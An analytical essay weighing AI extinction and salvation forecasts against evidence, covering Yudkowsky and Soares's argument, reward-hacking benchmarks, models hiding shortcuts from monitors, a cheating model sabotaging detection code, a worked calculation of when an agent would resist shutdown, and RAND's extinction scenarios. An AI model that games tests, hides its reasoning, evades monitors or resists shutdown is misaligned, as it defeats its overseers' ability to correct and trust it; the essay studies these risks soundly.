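# Do current AI capabilities support predictions of catastrophe or salvation?

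## The two predictions and the critics who doubt both

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people associate with thinking, such as translating a letter, reading a scan or proving a theorem. The best-known systems are large language models, which companies train first on vast amounts of text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Two predictions dominate public argument about AI's future. One is that AI will soon kill everyone, and the other is that it will soon end disease and poverty. The deflationary critics, a mixed group of researchers and writers, think both predictions overstate what AI is or will soon do. Quartz complained that the two louder camps drown these critics out.

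Both camps are talking about machines that do not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes this definition to show how little the builders agree. The term once included physical jobs such as making coffee or fixing a car. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that most of the field narrowed it when robotics lagged behind computing. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

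### What each side predicts

The best-known statement of the extinction prediction is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarises their view that OpenAI and its rivals are trying to build AI smarter than humans at everything and that success would end life on Earth. They argue this would happen because nobody knows how to give such a machine aims that leave room for people. "We do not mean that as hyperbole," they write. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* quotes that line, then rejects their case as a chain of thought experiments.

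An existential catastrophe can be human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a dictatorship nobody can ever overthrow. A person's stated probability that AI will cause one is called their p(doom). These figures are hard to compare because people mean different outcomes and time spans. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called himself "relatively an optimist" in 2025 while giving a 25 percent chance that things go "really really badly". He didn't specify a death toll or date in those words.

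People who think advanced AI is likely to kill or permanently disempower humanity are called doomers, a label many of them dislike. The label also fits most people who worry about AI only loosely. Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, pointed out that relatively few of those raising safety concerns say humanity is doomed. Even most researchers who think extinction is possible doubt that a single AI will suddenly gain the power to defeat everyone else, according to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*.

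On the other side, the investor Marc Andreessen calls intelligence "the ultimate engine of progress" and expects AI to be the most beneficial invention in history. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan summarizes Andreessen as concluding that people who push for delay are to blame for the deaths of sick and starving people whom AI could have helped. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects human and artificial intelligence to fuse in the mid-2040s. Critics call such people techno-utopians, meaning that they expect advanced AI to soon bring abundance, cures and far longer lives.

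Yudkowsky and Andreessen agree on more than their tone suggests. Brennan observes that both see nothing special about human minds, expect the future to get very strange very quickly, and think AI will do much to decide its course. Yudkowsky even wants much of what the optimists want. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, quotes Yudkowsky's hopes for "perfect health, immortality". Both sides assume that AI will soon far exceed humans and then quickly transform everything. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, call everyone who holds some version of this premise a "transformationalist". Public debate tends to skip their point that the question of whether AI will transform society at all comes logically before the question of whether the change will be good or bad.

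### From Good to Bostrom

Both predictions are older than current AI. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Irving John Good, a statistician who broke German codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War, wrote that once people design a good enough machine, they can set it to designing a better one. Good expected an "explosion" to follow, which may lead "to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race".

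Six years later, Good (1965) gave a fuller version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, those would design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", a phrase that now means rapidly accelerating progress from AI improving AI. The first such machine would be the last invention humans need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Using one economist's estimate of John Maynard Keynes's value to the world, Good valued the machine at a million Keyneses, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning the value could be negative.

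Good later changed his mind about whether the machine would save humanity. He opened his 1965 paper by declaring that human survival depends on building it early. In a short autobiographical note from 1998, he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would keep anyone from stopping the machines taking over. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat reports finding the note among papers that Good's assistant had kept.

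Good claimed too much when he wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion. Suppose each generation of machines is twice as good at design as the one before. If the next improvement is less than twice as hard to find, progress speeds up. If it is more than twice as hard, progress slows, even though machines are still building machines. We can't tell from Good's definition which case is real.

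In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge added that competition would drive people to build superintelligence whatever the danger, because the winner stood to gain so much. Fisher and Severini credit *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, with a huge influence on elite opinion. In it, Bostrom worked out how a superintelligent system might emerge, behave and threaten humanity. He argued that intelligence can serve almost any final aim, so intelligence alone would not make a machine kind, and its aims would determine what happened to everyone else.

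Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* breaks the resulting argument into five premises: superintelligence is possible and practical to build; it would be more or less all-powerful beside humans; it would be hostile by default; current research methods can produce it; and recent chatbots are a major step towards it. The argument also holds that a very difficult engineering effort could align the machine with human values. Early extinction requires all five premises to be true. Someone who gave each an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance of all five at about 33 percent, which is alarming but far from certain. The salvation prediction needs nearly the same premises, except hostility.

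### Four kinds of doubt

Some critics reject the concept. The linguist Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or near. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes the promise of AGI as largely marketing. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, doubts that superintelligence will arrive but thinks that pursuing it produces reckless experiments. These objections are useful against vague claims but have less force against a specific forecast, since a program can break into a hospital's computers whether or not anyone can define intelligence.

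Others accept that AI will matter a great deal but dispute how soon it will. They point to diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across firms and institutions, which took decades for electricity. In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, Samuel describes the "normal technology" story, in which society adapts to AI as it adapted to electricity and the internet. Slow diffusion would delay the cures and many of the harms. It would protect less well against harms that don't require wide adoption, such as a weapon that one person builds with a model's help.

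The computer scientist Ben Recht says in Science News that talk of imminent AGI can hide what AI is already doing to people. This objection is about priorities, so it could be right even if the extinction prediction were true.

The fourth group traces both predictions to one ideology. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, these are movements to enhance human beings, settle space with "posthuman" minds, build superhuman intelligence, reason better, do good efficiently and give great weight to the far future. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, Gebru and Torres argue in their paper that the values behind the pursuit of AGI are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American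 eugenics, and that AGI's builders use the language of safety to escape accountability. Torres says on the same page that the accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, and the effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. The science writer Adam Becker makes a related case in *More Everything Forever* (2025). According to Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*, Becker considers Silicon Valley's future of superintelligence and space settlement implausible and morally fraught.

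Part of this disagreement is about whose interests count. In a passage that Brennan quotes, Torres writes that for a longtermist, the worst thing about an AI apocalypse would be that trillions of future people would never be born, rather than the eight billion deaths. The person-affecting view counts only effects on particular people, here those already alive. What counts as a danger depends on which view one takes, because a patient who will die next year without a new drug has reason to fear delay and people not yet born do not.

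Brennan replies that Gebru and Torres treat a set of shared assumptions as a single creed. A medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common, but would be wrong to think they belong to one party. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan also thinks philosophy has less effect on what people worry about than Torres supposes. People who expect AI to threaten extinction within thirty years will worry about AI, and people who don't will worry more about climate change, because they disagree about a question of fact.

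That seems right, and more generally, where an idea came from does not settle whether it is true. But origins do affect how much weight testimony deserves. If a thousand people believe in superintelligence because they read the same books and work for the same firms, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a thousand separate judgements. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) says that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010, but grants that a serial doom-monger can "still be right".

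### What would count as support

In December 2026, the strongest public AI models work as agents, using tools to take actions over many steps as well as answering questions. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of those companies' research. More than a billion people use AI. The models' abilities are still uneven, superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, and no public model meets the definition of superintelligence. Methods for aligning and monitoring the models are imperfect.

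How far a record like that supports either prediction depends on four questions. A prediction is well supported only when there is evidence, not just argument, on all four.

| Question | Extinction | The end of a disease |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: can a system do it? | Could it design something lethal enough, or overpower those who resist? | Could it find a treatment that works in human bodies? |
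| Propensity: would it act so? | Would it pursue such an end, or obey a person who did? | Would it do honest research, or turn out results that only look good? |
| Opportunity: has it the access? | Can it reach networks, money, laboratories, weapons? | Can it reach data, laboratories, patients? |
| Defences and bottlenecks: what would stop or slow it? | Security, monitoring, distance, rival systems | Clinical trials, regulators, factories, price |

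Two more terms are needed to discuss propensity: misalignment and reward hacking. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims, or using means, that its developers did not intend. Reward hacking is a common and usually minor form of misalignment, in which a system scores well on a task in a way that defeats the task's purpose, for instance by editing the test that its program was supposed to pass. Evidence of reward hacking shows that developers do not always get the behaviour they trained for, which matters for predictions of cures as well as catastrophes, but it does not show that a system aims to kill people. A system with no harmful aim of its own can also cause harm if a person uses it to do so.

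People on both sides rely on two kinds of evidence that are weak alone. The first is that nothing terrible has happened yet. An observation favours one theory over another only if it is more likely under one than the other. Most versions of the extinction prediction concern machines more capable than today's, so they also implied that the world would be intact in 2026. If someone was evenly split between a theory that implied a 10 percent chance of disaster by now and a theory that implied none, the lack of a disaster should lower their confidence in the first theory from 50 percent to about 47. Also, no one could have survived to observe an extinction, however likely it was. The absence of a cure for cancer is equally weak evidence against the optimists, unless they promised one by now.

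Missed dates are more informative, though mostly about the forecaster's timing. Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, according to *I. J. Good*, an entry in Boys Who Cried AI, an online record of failed predictions. The missed date does not refute his argument about machines that design machines.

Extrapolating from a rising trend line has problems too. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal output to derive a law of accelerating progress, which he later extended to thought. He calculated that the curve would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini, who tell this story, compare it with Kurzweil's more careful version, in which each technology levels off in an S-shaped curve but a new one takes over, so the overall climb continues. Kurzweil may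 be right, but the early part of an S-curve looks just like the early part of an exponential, and nobody can tell from the data when a successor will appear. Critics who expect AI progress to flatten also need to explain why it would flatten now. In any case, a graph of test scores measures only capability and doesn't answer the other three questions.

### Why the experts disagree

If the two camps differed mainly in their values, new evidence would do little to settle their disagreement. To test whether values are the main difference, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyzed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The figures here come from the September 2026 revision of the study, which was first posted in December 2025. Language models extracted the guests' arguments about AI and sorted the premises into claims about present facts, forecasts,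 causes, definitions and values. The models then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for where their reasoning first split.

The study found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones about existential risk. About 82 percent of the resulting pairs contradicted each other outright. In those pairs, causal claims made up 40 percent of the root disagreements and forecasts 26 percent, both well above their shares of the guests' discussion. Present facts made up 19 percent, about half their share of the discussion, and values only 11 percent. The disagreement between the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy is typical. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and about whether the world could recover from a failure.

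Other disputes about AI have a different mix of root disagreements. Forecasts alone made up nearly half of those about jobs. In arguments about AI companions, values and definitions seemed to matter more, though the sample was too small to be sure.

These results call for caution because one host chose the guests, and people on a podcast may leave their values unspoken. The models' task did include recovering unstated premises, and two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but they did not check the later step of identifying where two arguments diverge. Koçak and colleagues also cite a separate project that brought opposing experts together for months, which gave unspoken values time to come up. That project also traced the dispute to forecasts and causes, and the experts' views converged little.

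Fisher and Severini would not be surprised by the stalemate. They regard the dispute as a philosophical clash between views of how technology changes history, and they doubt that technical expertise can settle it. The two findings are more compatible than they seem, because whether capability arrives gradually is a forecast, and people who lack decisive data rely on the history they find most instructive.

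## The argument that superintelligence would kill everyone

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. Their book's central claim is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes the book's three parts as the basic case for danger, a science-fiction story about one way disaster could happen, and proposals for what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story only as an example, so their conclusion depends on the basic case.

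That case is conditional, as the "if" in the title suggests. It could be sound even if nobody built a superintelligence for another century. Fast progress in AI doesn't confirm it either, though it does make the answer more urgent. The case comes down to five premises:

1. Developers grow modern AI by training it. They do not design it part by part.
2. Training does not reliably produce the aims that developers intend.
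3. Most aims, if something far more capable than people pursued them, would leave no room for people.
4. Such a system would win a conflict with humanity.
5. Humanity would get no second try.

The claims about growing and training are empirical and can be checked against today's systems, though the argument needs them to hold for future systems too. The claim that most aims leave no room for people is largely conceptual, because it concerns what follows from having an aim and the power to achieve it. The claim about conflict is partly a matter of definition, because a superintelligence that outperforms people at everything, including strategy, seems likely to win. But how much a program in a data centre can do to the physical world is an empirical question. Similarly, dead people cannot try again as a matter of logic, but whether they would have had useful warnings first is an empirical question.

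### What training produces

A language model is a huge collection of numbers, which an algorithm adjusts repeatedly during training so that the model's output scores better. No engineer decides what any particular number is for, and hardly anyone disputes that the model is "grown" in this sense. This does not mean that nobody can control the result. Breeders made dogs tame without knowing about genes, although they had thousands of years to do it and never had to control an animal smarter than themselves.

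On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares used an analogy with evolution to explain why an AI that is grown might have the wrong aims. Human beings evolved a liking for sweet and fatty food, which led them to eat well in the ancestral environment. Once technology gave them new options, such as Oreos and Doritos, the small gap between what they enjoyed and what helped them survive became a large one. Similarly, a model that is helpful in training may have picked up some other aim that happened to go along with helpfulness there. The difference might not show until the model had far more power over its surroundings.

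*Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this step the crux of the book and finds it "barely justified". It asks why AI systems should develop bizarre preferences when nearly all animals have normal ones. People, for example, like ice cream and not jet fuel. This is a fair point against the idea that training produces random aims. But people also use contraception, which prevents the reproduction that natural selection favoured, so an ordinary-looking preference can still miss the original target completely.

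One weakness in the analogy is that developers test a model, change the training and retest it, whereas no one inspected the results of natural selection and started again. Developers also train the model on an enormous written record of what people value. But they can correct only what their tests reveal, and they cannot safely test how a model behaves when it really could overpower them. Soares's analogy therefore gives a good reason to think that a model's aims could later diverge from those its developers intended. To support the book's title, it would have to show that this is much closer to certain.

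### How often agents cheat

Tests for reward hacking provide some of the best measurements of how far training misses its target. In December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a public tracker that tests for reward hacking in 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8 percent. The rate was 4.1 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

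The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, found much higher rates with its own test, CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates of 11 percent for Opus 5.5, which did best, 39 percent for Muse Spark 1.3, 75 percent for both Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78 percent for Grok. The rate for Opus 5.5 was nearly three times what Gray Swan measured, so a model's cheating rate means little without the name of the test.

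A common training method can teach models to cheat. A program checks each answer, and the training reinforces whatever led to a pass, even if that was copying an answer or using a hidden answer key. For example, an agent that has to produce a 3D rendering might fake one with an image generator.

This evidence supports the premise that training does not reliably produce the intended aims, since no developer asked for this behavior. But it counts against the stronger claim that aims go badly wrong however developers train. Rates of the behavior range from under 1 percent to over 60 percent on the same scenarios, which suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal. Instructions matter too. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that the simple instruction "Do your own work" sometimes keeps cheating under control.

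An agent that rarely cheats can still be unsafe. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day in ordinary work. If an agent cheats on 0.8 percent of its opportunities, and each is independent of the others, the probability that it cheats at least once in a hundred opportunities is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55 percent.

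A low rate may also mean that the cheating has become harder to see. In October 2026, Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a training run had accidentally penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts then fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Mazeika describes a similar danger when a model can tell that it is being monitored and evading the monitors is the most efficient way to earn its reward.

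### From cheating to wanting power

An AI that cheats on a task is behaving badly, but this falls well short of wanting power. The cheating serves that one task and usually ends with it. It is also often the easiest way to finish the task, whereas taking over anything would require a great deal of work.

The argument usually relies on instrumental goals, which are things worth having because they help with almost any other goal. Clark lists the standard ones in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*: staying switched on, protecting one's aims from alteration, acquiring resources and improving one's own abilities. For example, an agent whose only aim is to maximise a company's profit over ten years will fail if somebody switches it off or rewrites its aim in the second year. More money and more computers would help it succeed. The agent can act on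 these facts without fear, pride or consciousness, as long as it has an aim and is competent enough to see what serves it.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to survive and dominate. They said animals have that drive because their ancestors had to compete, and AI will lack it unless somebody builds it in. The computer scientist Stuart Russell counters that a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead, so any task gives a machine that plans ahead some reason to keep running, even without a survival instinct. LeCun has replied that designers can add safeguards to a machine's objective and correct bad behaviour when they find it.

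Russell's answer refutes the claim that self-preservation requires an evolved instinct, but it leaves open how strong the incentive would be. If an agent's only goal is to finish its task, and there is a 1 percent chance that someone will switch it off first, it succeeds 99 percent of the time without resisting. Suppose resisting would remove that risk but carry a 5 percent chance that people catch the agent and shut it down for good. Its success rate would fall to 95 percent, so the agent would not resist. On a ten-year project with a 50 percent chance of a shutdown, the same resistance would raise its success rate from 50 to 95 percent.

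So the same aim can produce obedience on a short task and resistance on a long one. This makes good behaviour in today's systems less reassuring, because most of their tasks are short and they would probably be caught if they resisted. It also means that LeCun's safeguards would have to keep working when resistance would serve the system's aim.

Not every agent has to reason like this. Clark objects to the assumption that a capable system must judge everything by its consequences and prefers Immanuel Kant's view that some principles bind regardless of the result. A system that firmly held to the rule "never resist a shutdown" would not calculate whether resisting served its goals. This avoids the argument about instrumental goals, but it depends on training a system to hold the rule reliably, which again raises the problem of giving a system the aims its developers intend.

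Another objection is that machines do not want anything. Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss the question of whether Stockfish, a chess program, "wants" to win: "That's between you and your dictionary." The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* replies that their predictions depend on the answer, and that much of their argument makes sense only if machines become conscious. Yudkowsky and Soares are right about chess, since anyone can predict that Stockfish will protect its queen without a theory of its inner life. But Stockfish has never tried to stop anyone from unplugging the computer, because its aims do not extend beyond the game. Predicting danger depends mainly on knowing how much of the world a system's aims cover and how far into the future they extend, and a system could have broad, lasting aims without being conscious.

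Evidence linking cheating to a bid for power would have to show the cheating spreading beyond the task where the model learned it, and some research suggests that it can. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also tried, in other tests, to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, it kept cheating, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The results support Gray Swan's view that low-stakes cheating can point to larger problems, and they offer a partial remedy.

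An agent would be even more worrying if it collected money or access it did not need for the job, carried an aim from one job to the next, or gave up a better score to avoid a shutdown. By this test, even the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, belongs with the cases of cheating. TechRadar presents it as the best-known case of reward hacking.

### Whether there would be room for people

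Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would kill everyone, though they do not expect it to hate people. SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a commercial study guide to their book, summarizes their reasoning. A machine with aims alien to ours would have little reason to keep people around for work, trade or company, because it could achieve those aims more efficiently in other ways. A human body, for example, takes at least 100 watts to run. To a system building factories, computers or interstellar probes, living things would be a convenient source of atoms and chemical energy.

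The figure of 100 watts can support the opposite conclusion. Eight billion people at 100 watts each use 0.8 terawatts, about five millionths of the roughly 170,000 terawatts of sunlight that the Earth receives. Growing their food takes much more sunlight than ends up in their bodies, but even several hundred times as much would be well under 1 percent of the total. A superintelligence that cared about people only slightly could easily leave them enough.

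The premise therefore holds only if the system does not care about people at all or has some reason to get rid of them. Both are possible. The system might be as indifferent to people as builders are to ants, whose nests they rarely move before pouring concrete, even though doing so would take almost no effort. It might also treat people as a threat, since they could try to switch it off or build a rival.

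The word "most" is harder to defend. An aim drawn at random from all possible aims would almost certainly have nothing to do with human welfare, but training doesn't draw at random. It starts from human writing and rewards behaviour that people like, however clumsily. Most books aren't gibberish, even though most possible strings of letters are, because writers don't choose letters at random. So even if most possible aims would be fatal, we can infer little from that about the aims training is likely to produce. The conceptual premise is plausible by itself, but nearly all its force depends on the empirical premise about training.

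### Pinker against Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker has long thought that arguments like this one start from faulty premises. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces his complaint that believers in AI doom begin with a couple of assumptions and add more dubious ones, without consulting biology, psychology or the history of technology. In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who has put the chance of extinction from AI between one in five and one in three, challenged Pinker to a public debate.

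Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, turned down the offer. He wrote that debates with an audience vote are a spectator sport and reward put-downs over accuracy. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", including the one in which a paperclip-making machine uses human bodies as raw material. He does think AI is dangerous, and a Chinese-language summary of the letter, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, lists bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained agents as the risks he takes seriously. He recommends careful safety engineering with independent oversight, liability and human control.

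Alexander replied with his own open letter, which quotes Pinker's first argument. According to Pinker, believers in doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power that they can extrapolate from animals to dull people, clever people and finally an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and not others, and that its knowledge of the world is limited to what observation and experiment have revealed.

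Alexander is more persuasive on whether intelligence is a single quantity, at least against the strong form of the claim that it is not. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and he sees no reason why later models should not be more intelligent still. He also cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single common factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in AI models' scores on any given benchmark, from grammar to software engineering, so models that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest. Alexander points to similar common factors in people, other primates and birds.

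He also argues that words like "bigger" and "smarter" are vague in close cases but usable in extreme ones. He borrows his example from a 2017 spoof paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues "proved" that machines can never be larger than people. The spoof reasons that size is not one thing, since some people are tall and thin and others short and wide, yet a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person.

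The common factor proves less than Alexander needs, however. If it explains 80 percent of the variation in scores, a model's score on a particular task will still typically differ from what its general level predicts by about 0.45 standard deviations (the square root of the unexplained 0.2), which is a considerable gap. The factor also describes only differences among models on the tests researchers chose. It doesn't measure how models compare with people, and it cannot show that the pattern extends to untested abilities, such as running a secret campaign against humanity.

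Alexander answers that if AI keeps improving, it should eventually beat people even at the things it does relatively badly. That follows if every relevant ability keeps rising past the human level. That rise is less certain for abilities that are hard to practise or score, because training needs something to reward.

Alexander also criticizes Pinker's record of predictions. He says that in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, Pinker expected progress to stall, and that he expected it again in 2022, during an argument with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. One of the failures at issue was a model's wrong answer to a simple question: how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add another? GPT-4 answered it correctly. In 2023 Pinker noted that models could not infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in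 the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". By autumn 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

According to IT之家, Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become. His record is a good reason to discount any new claim from him that AI is about to stop improving, and Alexander is right that nobody has a compelling argument for a ceiling just below the human level. But Pinker's failed predictions were all about capability, so they have no bearing on what a capable system would try to do.

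A superintelligence would still need observation and experiment to solve some problems in the physical world. Navier–Stokes is a poor guide to these problems because a mathematician or a model can work on it with only thought and a way to check proofs. Thought alone can't establish how a new virus behaves in human lungs if the existing data don't settle it. A superintelligence could get more out of those data, design better experiments and run many at once, so the need for experiment would slow it down without stopping it. The delay would still matter because experiments take place in laboratories, where people might notice them. The need for experiment would also slow the rapid cures that optimists expect.

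Pinker is right that intelligence does not imply a wish to dominate. This is essentially LeCun's objection, and it has the same weakness. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, one participant quotes Pinker's remark about a tool that develops "an alpha-male lust for domination" and objects that Pinker has not understood the other side. Nobody needs to assume such a lust if power is useful for almost any large and lasting aim. To defeat the book's argument, Pinker would have to show that developers will not build systems with such aims, or that they can make such systems accept correction. The low cheating rates of the best models are some evidence that developers can do this, but the models had little to gain by cheating in those tests.

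In November, Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) returned to the subject at much greater length. Hollis Robbins promptly responded with *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), a humorous piece written in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, a champion of individualism, which scores the debate two and a half points to one in Pinker's favor. Robbins also notes how much Alexander and Pinker share. Both think AI is dangerous and want regulation, but they disagree about whether people will stay in control of it.

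### Winning a conflict

According to Robbins, one of Pinker's arguments in November was that AI depends on people for chips and electricity, and that this dependence is insurance against an apocalypse. Alexander answers that people will hand over control themselves.

Pinker and Alexander are each right about a different situation. A system that killed the people who run power stations tomorrow would soon lose power, so AI's dependence on people is a strong defence against a sudden attack by anything like today's systems. That defence weakens as machines take over mines, factories and power grids, and companies have good commercial reasons to let them. One ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, follows this sequence. In the passage that Pinker quotes, the AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before it releases its biological weapons. The protection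 Pinker describes is therefore real, but people's decisions could either end it or preserve it.

Superhuman ability is decisive in chess, where both players start with equal armies and see the whole board. You can be certain that Stockfish will beat you even if you can't predict a single move. But no program can win with only a king, and an AI in conflict with humanity might start with very few resources and would have to act on incomplete information. Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, suggests that intelligence may have diminishing returns, with each extra unit adding less power than the one before. If so, a system could be far more intelligent than any person and still lose to billions of people who own nearly everything.

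Good planning makes up for a shortage of weapons in some conflicts but not in others, so how much intelligence can substitute for material advantage is an empirical question with no general answer. Killing everyone is also harder than defeating every army, because it means reaching people in remote places, a problem that researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, have studied in detail. But an AI would not need to fight everyone at once. It could pay people, deceive them or work for one government against another. The premise that a superintelligence would win is therefore quite plausible if the system has wide access to money, machinery and human helpers, and weak if it lacks them.

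### Getting it right the first time

In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler uses space probes to explain why there would be no second try at controlling a superintelligence. Until a craft enters the Martian atmosphere, engineers have only approximated the conditions it will meet. The Mars Polar Lander, which cost more than a hundred million dollars, seems to have crashed because of something its engineers had not fully anticipated. Yudkowsky and Soares think controlling a superintelligence would be harder than the most difficult of these missions, since rocket scientists at least have a precise science to work with.

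The comparison is partly apt, because tests on a system that cannot defeat its developers may not predict the behaviour of one that can. As the calculations about shutdown above show, resistance may become worthwhile only when it is likely to succeed. If the first system able to defeat its developers had hostile aims and won, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

But a probe lands once, whereas AI companies release a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last. The Effective Altruism Forum review raises the possibility that people would notice serious misalignment well before a system could cause extinction. To some extent they already have, since researchers have measured cheating, traced it to features of training and found ways to reduce it, all on systems that could not have killed everyone. If capability keeps increasing in small steps, developers get many tries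 at nearly the same problem, and only the last small increase is untested. If an intelligence explosion takes AI from roughly human level to far beyond it within weeks, most of that practice will have been on systems quite unlike the one that could kill everyone.

Noticing a problem is also easier than fixing it. Google's accidental penalty made a model's shortcuts less visible without removing them, and a company that looked only at the visible ones would have thought its training had worked. Even a clear warning helps only if companies slow down in response. Pinker is less reassuring on this point than on most others. IT之家 reports that he had not expected AI companies to release their products so recklessly.

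## RAND's study of how AI could cause human extinction

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of what an AI would physically have to do to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the work with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would want to. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, so a collapse of civilisation that left survivors didn't qualify.

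The RAND researchers started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove it. A single convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one would prove less, since the team might have overlooked a route. The study was an analysis on paper and tested no AI model, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* calls it a war game.

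### Nuclear war, pathogens and heat

Nine countries hold just over 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer's team found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction with them, concluding that some people would survive even if an AI launched them all. The explosions could not directly hit everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all usable farmland.

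The RAND team was less sure about engineered diseases. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually repopulate the planet. Vermeer thinks somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with a lethality near 100 percent, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The AI would still have to infect communities that cut themselves off. The team could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario but did not rule it out.

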